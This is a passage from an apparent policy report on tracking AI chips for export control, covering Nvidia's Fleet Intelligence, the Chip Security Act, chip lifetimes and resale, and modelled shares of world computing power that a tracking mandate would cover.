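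A cloud company's customers can also make demands through their contracts. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence to cloud tenants as well as owners, so a bank or an AI developer could refuse to rent machines without it. That would persuade a provider with mostly American or European clients, but a provider that depends on Chinese clients is unlikely to face that demand, and an owner that uses its own chips has no tenants to make it. Nvidia has reportedly told cloud providers to keep at least 51 per cent of their computing services with customers outside China, so it is already trying to influence how owners use their chips after the sale.

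Landlords also have some influence. In April 2026 the owner of a Malaysian data centre ended Megaspeed's contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. A lease could require a location check, just as it requires insurance. Eviction is a poor penalty, though, because the tenant takes the chips away and outsiders may lose track of them.

BIS could use export licences to ask for information about old chips, for example by approving new shipments only to buyers that had installed the check on every chip they owned. This would motivate companies that need a licence and have a fair chance of getting one. But after the Commerce Department's new restrictions in November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware. While shipments are blocked, a data centre in Malaysia can't get new chips by reporting its old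 ones. The department could restore the incentive by reopening shipments to owners that cooperate.

A law could order owners to install the check, and large American companies would probably obey. The Chip Security Act doesn't do this, because its duty applies to chips sent abroad. The bill was still awaiting final votes on 4 December 2026.

The United States enforces its laws against foreign owners mainly by penalizing them and cutting off their supplies. David Peters, who leads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told the February hearing that penalties could begin at four times the value of an unlawful deal, but he also warned against discouraging companies from reporting their own violations. A cloud company with lenders and a reputation to protect would fear such a penalty, but a shell company can close before paying it.

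### Four groups of owners

The owners whose reports would be most useful for export control are the least willing to install a check. Large American cloud companies would be the easiest group to reach, since five of them hold most of the world's AI computing power. They may still dislike Fleet Intelligence, because it sends Nvidia data on how heavily they use their chips, and Google and Amazon design rival chips. A check that reported only identity and country would reveal less about their business. Their reports would do little to help catch smugglers, since nobody seriously expects a company like Google to smuggle its H100s into China. The reports would be much more useful for verifying a treaty that limited American computing power.

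Foreign cloud companies vary more in their willingness to install an update. IREN, an Australian company, tried Fleet Intelligence before its general release. Such a company depends on Nvidia for new chips, and the tool gives it a cheap way to show auditors that its old ones haven't moved. A provider that plans to sell servers on to China has a strong reason to avoid the tool. Location reports from foreign cloud companies are valuable because some diversion starts with lawful foreign buyers. Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia.

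Compulsory attestation could also expose fake inventories. US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Supermicro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion in servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware, the alleged scheme used falsified paperwork and dummy server shells, and the real hardware was moved out after inspections. An empty shell can't sign a challenge, so it would fail a check that required fresh signatures from Blackwells. It might still pass as a Hopper server, because the current tool doesn't require signatures from Hoppers.

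Military computing sites and some government laboratories are isolated or classified, and may forbid the contact with an outside cloud service that Fleet Intelligence needs. A refusal from such a site is therefore weak evidence that the owner is dishonest. Conditions on purchases or repairs can't change a classified site's security rules, but its owner might accept a visit from a vetted inspector instead. A treaty inspector would have good reason to worry about an American military laboratory, even though American export controllers have little.

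Holders of diverted chips would almost never install a check. A truthful report from an H100 in Shenzhen would reveal a breach of export rules and perhaps help investigators find the supplier. An amnesty might persuade a few holders to come forward. Holders generally can't buy openly from Nvidia or claim on its warranty, and Nvidia may not know who they are. Huang told the Senate that smuggling happened "somewhere down the road", among the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers. In his written statement, which CBS News published as *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

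Honest owners would still help investigators by installing the update, because fewer non-reporting chips would be left to find. Suppose 450,000 of the 7 million chips have been diverted to prohibited users, none of whom installs the check. At today's level of coverage, about one non-reporting chip in 15 would be a diverted one. That share would rise to about one in eight if half the lawful chips reported, and to more than half if 95 per cent did. Nvidia or BIS would still need sales records to trace each non-reporting chip from its first buyer, and chips at isolated sites would not report either.

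## How fast old chips leave service

Even chips whose owners refuse every update will eventually leave service. If that took only two or three years, governments could track new sales and wait for the older chips to disappear. Claims about a chip's lifetime run from under three years to about nine, partly because people mean different things by "lifetime". Accountants mean the years over which a company charges the purchase price against its profits. Investors care how long a chip earns more than it costs to run, and engineers care how long it takes to break for good. Only breakage or scrapping takes a chip out of the untracked stock. A chip with no value in the accounts and no further use to its first owner may still be able to train a model.

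### Write-off schedules

A company that buys a $30,000 chip deducts the cost from its profits over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation. The deduction is $10,000 a year over three years, or $5,000 a year over six. Lengthening the schedule therefore raises current reported profit without any change to the chip.

Between 2017 and 2024, the large cloud companies lengthened the depreciation schedules for their servers. Amazon went from three years to six, and Alphabet and Microsoft went from four to six, according to theCUBE Research. In January 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. Its filing, quoted in *Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham 2025), gave a faster pace of technology development as the reason. In the same month, Meta extended the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which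 lowered its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley 2026). Amazon's servers probably hadn't become less durable just as Meta's became more so, so the schedules are better read as managers' forecasts.

Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, thinks these forecasts are far too long. He puts the real economic life of a GPU at two to three years, and Nvidia replied that its customers' four to six years reflect how long they actually use the chips, according to the National Law Review. Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) contrasts this with a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that software can keep even old hardware productive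 for longer. Rajgopal doesn't think Nadella's point settles the dispute, because old chips can keep working while companies still spread their cost too slowly in their accounts.

The dispute matters less for tracking than for investors. Burry compares the AI build-out to the computer-leasing boom of the late 1960s, when leasing companies wrote off IBM mainframes over eight years and IBM used four. The leasing companies were right that the machines would last. But rents collapsed when IBM launched its next generation, and by 1970 the companies' shares had fallen by roughly 80 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*. If the same thing happened to AI chips, investors would lose a lot of money, but most of the chips would still work.

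A fully depreciated chip has a book value of zero, so an inspector who checked book values instead of the equipment list could overlook it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after writing them off.

### What an old chip earns

Rents give a better idea of how long owners will want to keep their chips. In the newsletter article *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) collected rents for the H100. It rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and by October 2025 a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour. One-year contracts rose to $2.35 by March 2026, and in mid-September the spot price, for chips rented without a long contract, was $2.75. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, counts the rents of older chips as evidence against Burry's warning.

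Resale prices are harder to find. Epoch AI cites anecdotal evidence that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release. In September 2026, Nvidia showed investors a chart in which its hardware kept much of its value well beyond five years. Burry objects that the chart shows modeled future rents over an assumed eight-year life, not actual sales. Rajgopal adds that few used AI chips are sold, so the price at any one moment can be misleadingly high or low.

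The A100 is the best test of how long a chip can stay profitable, because Nvidia first sold it in 2020. Zeoli says it now rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about 5 cents an hour for electricity and 36 cents for hosting, which covers space, cooling and a power connection in a data centre. If the owner gets the lowest rent and finds customers 70 per cent of the time, or 6,132 hours a year, the chip brings in about $6,250. Hosting costs about $3,150, because the data centre charges for idle hours too, and electricity for the busy hours costs about $300. The owner, who recovered the purchase price long ago, is left with about $2,800 a year before staff and repairs.

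On those assumptions, the owner breaks even at a rent of about 56 cents an hour. A100 rents have fallen by an average of 18 per cent a year. If that continues, the cheapest A100s will reach 56 cents in about three years, nine years after the model's launch, and those that now rent for $1.58 will reach it in about five. At least one cloud company, CoreWeave, is planning on a similar timescale. In August 2026 it signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029.

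An owner may still remove a profitable chip early. Hosting costs about ten times as much as electricity in this example. A company that can't get more power or space could earn more by replacing the A100 with a Blackwell. It would then have good reason to sell the A100 to someone with spare power and space, since a chip that can clear $2,800 a year is worth more than scrap.

Cloud companies eventually retire old models. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100, Nvidia's flagship before the A100, after eight years. Google Cloud retired its last P100s, which are one generation older, on 21 September 2026, after nine years. In August 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of CUDA, the software most AI programs need to run on its chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that mentions of the V100 and P100 in research papers will each fall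 by about a third this year, while those of the A100 stay level. Zeoli notes that none of the cloud retirements happened because the chips had stopped working, and some of the chips may be running elsewhere.

### Interruptions and dead chips

The most quoted evidence on failures is a log that Meta published in 2024. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the company had 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory another 72. At that rate, 100 chips would have about nine such faults a year, which people often report as a 9 per cent failure rate.

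But Meta was counting interruptions. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so an error on one stops them all until the operators restart from a saved copy of the model. The chip that caused the error often recovers. For example, an H100 with a damaged row of memory can switch to a spare row after a reset and keep working.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff handle GPU errors on Delta, a research computer in Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. In one incident, the processor that controls a GPU's housekeeping stopped responding. The staff let the other jobs on that machine finish and then rebooted it, which cleared the error. This took 23 hours in all. The staff replace GPUs that repeatedly run out of spare memory rows.

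Counts of replaced chips are much lower than counts of errors. Zeoli reports that the operators of Delta replaced four of 448 A100s over 895 days and two of 608 H100s over 146 days, or 0.36 and 0.82 per cent a year. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements, and Cui and colleagues found that Delta's H100s were busy only about 20 per cent of the time in their first months. A data centre that runs its H100s day and night might lose more. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's V100s were used more heavily, at over 80 per cent utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4 per cent of those 27,756 chips ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault too large for the chip to correct, but that figure excludes other kinds of fault.

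*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites higher hardware failure rates at IBM, of 2 to 5 per cent a month. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor, and repaired hardware goes back into service.

The most pessimistic figure comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge ran from 2012 to 2019. Its GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, converts this into an annual loss of 30 per cent of all computing power. That looks too high even for Titan. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical paper that uses a cleaned version of the Titan records, counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 GPUs, or 22 per cent, over nearly seven years. At *GATE*'s rate, 59 per cent would have failed within three years. The 2.8-year average may mostly describe the GPUs that did fail.

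Epoch AI's model assumes a chip lifespan between those implied by Titan and the Llama 3 log. The average is five years with a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two thirds of chips fail between three and a half and six and a half years. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a typical lifespan of three to six years. In February 2025 it estimated that failures had removed about 7 per cent of Nvidia's installed computing power, or up to 27 per cent on pessimistic assumptions. The central figure was low mainly because the chips were young. Hoppers, which had been on sale for a little over two years, supplied 77 per cent of the total. Epoch AI also says that Titan and Llama 3 both give lower bounds on lifespan, because many of the recorded failures weren't fatal.

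### How much of the stock would be left

The table shows the fraction of a batch of chips that would still work after three, five and seven years. The first row uses GATE's constant rate, under which the surviving fraction after *t* years is *e*^(−0.3*t*). The second uses Epoch AI's standard assumption. The third uses the longest average life that Epoch tested, nine years, with the same standard deviation.

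| Retirement curve | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant loss of 30% a year | 41% | 22% | 12% |
| Average life of 5 years | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| Average life of 9 years | nearly 100% | over 99% | 91% |

The nine-year curve fits the recent evidence best. If chips lasted only five years on average, half of all A100s from 2020 and 2021 would be out of service by now, and cloud companies would be unlikely to sign contracts for them that run to 2029. However, no H100 is much more than four years old, and newer chips run hotter, so a generation might wear out sooner than its predecessors. A cautious planner would use both of the lower rows.

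Chipmakers had sold about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, nearly all of it untracked and about 60 per cent of it less than a year old. With an average life of five years, roughly 28 million H100e would still work in 2029 and 11 million in 2031, which is more than chipmakers had sold in total by the end of 2024. With an average life of nine years, 38 million would still work in 2031 and 28 million in 2033. These figures exclude untracked chips sold after September 2026 but before a mandate takes effect, which under the Chip Security Act would be December 2027 at the earliest.

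Waiting therefore does little to reduce the number of old chips for at least three years, and perhaps seven. Their share of the world's computing power falls much faster because quarterly sales of computing power grow about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI leaves retired chips in its totals for the same reason.

### Chips that change hands

When an owner sells a chip, it soon moves to another data centre. Five large American companies own about 71 per cent of AI computing power, so most of the stock is fairly easy to account for while they keep it. Suppose one of them replaced 80,000 H100s and sold them as 10,000 eight-chip servers, 100 to each buyer. A regulator would then have to find 100 owners instead of asking one company, and some of those owners would be brokers planning to resell the servers.

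Epoch AI roughly estimates that chips on their second owner make up less than a twelfth of Nvidia's total computing power, assuming that the average GPU stays in its first data centre for three years and that the total grows by a factor of 2.3 each year. A twelfth of 40 million H100e is 3.3 million. That is an upper limit, and most of these sales are presumably lawful, but it is several times larger than any estimate of the number of smuggled chips.

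Rajgopal describes Meta as a company that never sells its chips, and Google and Amazon have so far kept nearly all the chips they design themselves. Smaller cloud companies are more likely to sell, especially if they get into financial trouble. Zeoli reports that loans secured on GPUs run for three to five years, and Burry warns that much of the current building boom depends on such debt. If rental prices for chips fell and a cloud company went bankrupt, its lenders would sell its chips to the highest bidder. Owners would probably scrap few H100s in a crash, but tens of thousands could pass from a company that Nvidia knows to buyers it has never dealt with. The Chip Security Act would cover such sales only if the chips were exported or already abroad.

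Old chips are already hard to track through public sources. Air Street Press uses such sources to list who runs Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and by July 2026 its list included 41,208 A100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has sold about a million A100s and A800s since 2022, so the list covers roughly 4 per cent of them.

### Repairs and shortages

Some broken chips return to service even where Nvidia is not allowed to help. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms specialised in repairing banned Nvidia chips, mainly H100s and A100s, and that one firm in Shenzhen was repairing up to 500 a month. Some of the A100s may have been bought lawfully, because Chinese companies could buy them until the 2022 controls, but this is less likely for the H100s.

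Repairs can keep many more chips in service. If 10 per cent of a smuggler's chips failed every year and nobody could mend them, 59 per cent would be left after five years. If repair shops revived seven out of ten failed chips, the yearly loss would be 3 per cent, and 86 per cent would be left. Chips beyond repair can supply parts for the others.

Shortages also keep old chips running. In the October 2026 interview, Zuckerberg said that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing power was still scarce. Burry accepts that older chips have been earning more, but calls this "a sign of scarcity due to memory and power shortages" and expects their rental prices to fall once supply improves and Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips arrive in large numbers. He may be right, but owners decide each year whether to switch a chip off, and very few will do so while the shortage lasts.

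China's shortage is partly the result of American policy, so it could continue after supply recovers elsewhere. A Chinese company that can't buy Blackwells will pay more to keep its H100s working than an American company that can replace them. The limits on shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that the US announced in November 2026 will probably have a similar effect on owners there. Old chips are therefore likely to stay in service longest in the countries where export control officials most want to count them.

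## What share of computing power a mandate would cover

Most of the old chips will still be working in 2029, so for the next few years the share of computing power covered by a tracking mandate can rise only as tracked chips are added. How fast it rises depends on how quickly sales grow and which sales the mandate covers. Epoch AI estimates sales and growth but not coverage, so the coverage figures below are this report's own calculations from Epoch's data. They optimistically assume that every chip subject to a mandate is properly tracked.

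### A rule on every new chip

Suppose a rule applies to every new AI chip in the world from a certain day, and yearly sales of computing power have always grown by a factor of *g* and will continue to. The total stock then grows by the same factor. If every chip stays in use, the earlier formula for the untracked share after *t* years reduces to 1/*g*^*t*.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from sales since 2024 that the total stock of AI computing power was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The stock at the end of September was about 40 million H100e, nearly all of it untracked. At that rate, the total would reach 100 million H100e after one year, 250 million after two and 625 million after three. If tracking had begun at the end of September, the original 40 million would make up 40 per cent of the total after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6 per cent after three.

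The assumption that sales have always grown by a factor of 2.5 a year fits well enough. It implies that the last quarter of 2025 accounts for about a fifth of everything sold up to then. Epoch AI's figures give the same share, with about 4 million H100e sold that quarter out of a total of 20 million. Sales grew at other rates in earlier years, but they were too small then to matter much.

Coverage also starts slightly above zero because about 100,000 GPUs are already on Fleet Intelligence. They make up between 0.25 per cent (if they are all H100s) and 0.6 per cent (if they are all Blackwells) of the stock. The scenarios below ignore them.

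Installation delays would lower the covered share, because it counts only working chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a gap of one quarter between sale and use as its reference case. With that gap, untracked chips would keep entering service for three months after the rule began, and they would make up 50 per cent of working chips after one year, 20 per cent after two and 8 per cent after three. The gap may be shrinking. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

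### A later start

Because sales are growing, the last months before a rule takes effect add more untracked chips than any earlier months. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the stock grows about 1.6 times (the square root of 2.5) during a six-month delay. With that delay, 10 per cent of computing power would be untracked three years after the law was signed, instead of 6 per cent.

The Chip Security Act allows a delay of up to a year. If the president signed the bill in December 2026 and the Commerce Department took the full year, the untracked stock would grow from about 50 million H100e to about 126 million before the duty began.

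Rehman points out that the deadlines are upper limits and wants the public to press the department to move much faster. A rule that began in mid-2027 would start with about 80 million untracked H100e, which is more than makers had sold in total by September 2026 but 46 million fewer than if the rule began in December. Most of those 46 million would stay in the United States, where the bill doesn't apply. About 8 million would probably go to countries where it does, slightly more than the 7 million H100e those countries hold now.

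A year's notice also lets buyers who dislike tracking buy chips without it before the mandate begins. AI chips are scarce, so a rush would probably have little effect on total sales, but more of the last untracked chips could go to the buyers investigators worry about most.

### Slower growth and retirement

Sales of computing power can't grow by 2.5 times a year for long without enormous spending. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so buyers who want 2.5 times as much computing power have to spend about 1.9 times as much. At that rate, spending would reach nearly $14 trillion a year in 2030, assuming the cost of buildings and power rose at the same pace. Epoch sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing rapidly after 2026.

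Construction times could slow growth in computing power too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how AI developers once needed only to rent a little computing power, then had to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, and now depend on new data centres and more chip factories. Investors prefer to see results from one stage before paying for another ten times as large, so growth slows as each stage takes longer to build.

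In the most pessimistic simple case, sales stop growing on the day the rule begins. After years of growth at 2.5 times a year, the existing stock equals only about 13 months of sales at the current rate. If sales then stayed flat for three years, untracked chips would make up 13 months' worth out of 49, or 27 per cent. If sales instead fell to half the current rate, 42 per cent would still be untracked after three years.

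The untracked share falls faster with flat spending than with flat sales, because the same money buys more computing power each year. If the growth factor changes from *g* to *h* on the first day, the untracked share after *t* years is 1/(1 + (ln *g*/ln *h*)(*h*^*t* − 1)). Flat spending would give an *h* of 1.3, so with *g* at 2.5, 19 per cent would be untracked after three years.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, suggests a figure in between. Dean expected a shortage of silicon wafers to slow the growth of chip production after 2027 from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25. Chips would also become 1.35 times as efficient each year, so sales of computing power would grow about 1.69 times a year. At that rate, 13 per cent of computing power would still be untracked after three years. This case deserves more attention than the others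 because the slowdown would begin at about the same time as the bill's duty.

The untracked share falls a little as old chips stop working. If chips last five years on average, about 70 per cent of the untracked stock will still work three years after a rule begins. These retirements lower the untracked share from 6 to 5 per cent with steady growth, and from 27 to about 20 per cent with flat sales. If chips last nine years on average, retirement makes almost no difference over those three years.

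### Chips the rule does not reach

The estimates so far assume that the rule covers every new chip. If it covers only a fraction *c* of new computing power, the untracked share is 1 − *c*(1 − 1/*g*^*t*), which can never fall below 1 − *c*.

For the Chip Security Act, *c* is small because the duty applies only to chips abroad. Epoch AI estimates that only 18 per cent of AI computing power has gone to countries other than the United States and China. If future sales divide in the same way, the bill would cover 11 per cent of the world's computing power after one year, 15 per cent after two and 17 per cent after three. Even if sales were flat, it would cover 13 per cent after three years, so coverage depends much less on sales growth than on which chips the bill applies to.

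The mandate would also cover American chips sold lawfully to China. There are unlikely to be many, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling its licensed H200s there, as Eastland reports.

The 18 per cent could easily shrink. Washington's new limits on shipments to Southeast Asia apply to part of it. Dean also expected owners outside the United States and China to hold only 5 per cent of the world's computing power by the end of 2027, down from 9 per cent. That forecast is not a direct measure of where chips will be, because American companies own many of the chips in other countries. If only 10 per cent of new chips went to countries where the duty applied, coverage would level off near 10 per cent.

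The bill would cover a much larger share of the chips held outside the United States and China. The untracked share of those chips would fall to 6 per cent after three years, as in the simplest case. This is a fairer measure for export control, though it leaves out chips in the United States that a smuggler could buy second-hand. For a treaty that limits AI development, the relevant measure is the bill's worldwide coverage, which is low.

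A worldwide agreement might bring American data centres under the rule and still miss chips from makers that refused to take part, possibly including Huawei. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Nvidia supplies a little over 60 per cent of the world's computing power, so Huawei's current share of new supply is at most about 2.5 per cent. If Huawei kept that share and stayed out of the agreement, 9 per cent rather than 6 per cent of the world's computing power would be untracked after three years.

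The gap would be much larger inside China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after official exports of Nvidia chips paused. A mandate on Western makers could therefore cover over 90 per cent of the world's computing power and still miss most of the new chips in China.

### The scenarios compared

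The table shows the percentage of the world's AI computing power that would still be untracked. Years are counted from the date the rule would begin if it were not delayed. Unless a row states otherwise, every new chip is tracked, sales grow 2.5-fold each year, and no chips are retired.

| Scenario | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest case | 40% | 16% | 6% |
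| Sales grow 3.3 times a year throughout | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Sales grow 2.25 times a year throughout | 44% | 20% | 9% |
| Tracking starts six months late | 63% | 25% | 10% |
| Tracking starts a year late | 100% | 40% | 16% |
| Growth slows to 1.69 times a year when tracking starts | 45% | 24% | 13% |
| Spending on chips stays flat | 49% | 29% | 19% |
| Sales of computing power stay flat | 52% | 35% | 27% |
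| Chips last five years on average | 38% | 14% | 5% |
| Huawei stays outside the rule | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| Rule reaches only chips outside the US and China | 89% | 85% | 83% |
| The same rule starts a year late | 100% | 89% | 85% |

The last row is closest to the Chip Security Act. If the president signed it in December 2026 and the tracking requirement began a year later, about 15 per cent of the world's computing power would be on tracked chips at the end of 2029. If growth in computing power slowed to 1.69 times a year once the requirement began, the share would be 14 per cent. Applying the rule to new chips inside the United States would raise coverage far more than an earlier start or faster growth.

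### The same chips in a larger total

In the simplest case the untracked share falls to 6 per cent in three years, but the untracked stock is still 40 million H100e.

Nvidia's older Ampere generation fell from 87 per cent of the computing power of all working Nvidia chips in the last quarter of 2022 to 21 per cent in the last quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The total computing power of Ampere chips rose by about a tenth over the same period because Nvidia kept selling them for a while, so anyone trying to locate them had slightly more to find.

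The same figures allow a rough check of the formula. If tracking had begun at the end of 2022 and applied only to Hopper, the generation after Ampere, the formula would give an untracked share of 22 per cent, because Nvidia's total grew about 4.6-fold over the next two years. Epoch's estimate for Ampere and everything older is 23 per cent. The test is weak, since the growth and the shares come from the same model, but the close match suggests that late sales of old chips and early retirements roughly cancelled out.

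The amounts will be much larger under the Chip Security Act. Of the 126 million H100e that would exist when the Act's mandate began, close to 90 million would still work three years later if chips lasted five years on average. That is more than twice all the computing power sold up to September 2026.

Some risks shrink as untracked chips become a smaller share of the world's stock. The clearest is the risk to the balance of computing power between countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about 3 per cent of the world's stock. If smuggling had stopped then, those chips would make up 0.5 per cent of the stock by December 2027, and would do less and less to help China keep up.

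Competition between leading AI companies works similarly. OpenAI's computing power grew about four times a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a rival that started with the same amount in a fixed, hidden cluster would have a quarter of OpenAI's computing power after one year and a sixteenth after two.

Other risks depend on the absolute amount of computing power. The smuggled chips together had about as much as xAI did at the end of 2025. If someone could gather them in one place in 2027 or 2030, they would be enough to train whatever xAI could train at the end of 2025. The chips are probably spread over many sites and owners, which makes this harder, but growth in American data centres does nothing to prevent it.

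The difficulty of finding a hidden cluster also depends on the amount of untracked computing power. Someone who wanted 100,000 H100e would need to divert 0.25 per cent of an untracked stock of 40 million. Three years later, the cluster would be less than 0.02 per cent of the world's computing power, but still 0.25 per cent of the untracked stock. Inspectors would have just as many places to search, unless owners had declared or updated some of the old chips.

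### How earlier projections have held up

A year ago, the outlook for coverage would have seemed better. Using data up to late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent range of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, a rule covering every new chip would leave only 3 per cent of capacity untracked after three years, less than half the share in the simplest case above.

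The newer figure of 2.5 is outside that range. Epoch had fitted a single trend line to the whole period, including 2023, when growth reached roughly six times a year after the release of ChatGPT and the H100. The line fit the past reasonably well, but the surge made it too steep for the years that followed. From 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025, growth of 3.3 times would give about 53 million a year later. Epoch's more recent growth rates imply 39 to 42 million.

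Epoch AI also sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Data from the next few quarters should help settle this. If Rubin brings growth back above 2.5, coverage would rise faster than in the simplest case. If growth stays low even with Rubin on sale, the slower scenarios become more likely.

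The AI 2027 forecast has been closer to the actual total. In April 2025, Dean predicted 18 million H100e by the end of that year, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch counts about 20 million sold by the end of 2025, with around 16 million of them in use. Sales probably passed 40 million in about September 2026, three months ahead of the forecast.

However, two errors in the forecast partly cancelled out. Dean estimated that the stock was 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and would slightly more than double in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year, which implies a starting point nearer 7 million. Coverage depends on the growth rate, not the size of the starting stock, so the forecast's accuracy on the total gives only limited support to its long-term growth rate of 2.25.

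Dean derived that rate from the supply side by multiplying the gain in chip efficiency by the growth in production. He expected two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one chip). This approach improves on extending a trend line because it identifies what would have to change for growth to speed up or slow down. The wafer shortage he expected after 2027 hasn't had time to appear, so the part of his forecast that matters most for the bill is still untested.

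### Data that would narrow the range

Chipmakers already have the most useful data. If Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD published their quarterly chip shipments by model and country of delivery, the growth rate and the 18 per cent figure would no longer depend on revenue estimates and customs records. Regular totals for a few regions would be enough, so the companies wouldn't have to name their customers.

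Figures for China would still be uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates of about 2.8 million H100e each, but claims to be right only within an order of magnitude, because nobody knows how much computing power China rents abroad or how many chips smugglers bring in. Only the smuggling affects the split by location, because a chip smuggled from Malaysia to China moves from the 18 per cent to China's share, while a chip that China rents in Malaysia stays in the 18 per cent.

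Nvidia could also state which models Fleet Intelligence covers and in which countries. A quarterly figure in H100e would show whether Nvidia's new requirement for foreign cloud companies was raising coverage before any law took effect.

Cloud companies could report how many chips they retire each year and whether they scrap or sell them. This matters most if sales slow, since retirement then lowers the untracked share after three years by about seven percentage points instead of two.

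On 4 December Eastland reported that Congress could release the defence package within days. Its text will be the first to settle some of the largest uncertainties, including how long the Commerce Department has to act and whether the mandate still excludes chips inside the United States. Covering new chips there would raise the long-run limit on coverage from 18 per cent of the world's computing power to about 90 per cent.

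## What AI work the untracked chips can still do

Untracked chips can do as much work each day as before, even if their share of the world's computing power becomes very small. AI companies use their chips mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer questions or write software. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, but a single server may be enough to run it for a few users.

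### From chips to training runs

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so 40 per cent of the peak is a reasonable average. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives for one H100:

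989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day

OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4 in 2022, according to outside estimates. Ten thousand H100s perform 3.4 × 10^23 operations a day, so they would need 59 days to do the same training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the most of any training run it knew of. A group of 100,000 H100s would need 147 days for that.

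| Cluster | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | GPT-4 scale (2 × 10^25) | Grok 4 scale (5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 97 days | 1.6 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 days | 59 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 1 day | 6 days | 147 days |

We can check this method against DeepSeek-V3 because its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, published the details in December 2024. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so it took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 2,048 chips would finish in 47 days. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main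 training run, which is 54 days on the same number of chips.

The table covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A group that had to work out its own methods would need several times the computing power in the table, while one that copied published methods would need less than that.

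### Better methods and bigger runs

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14). At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

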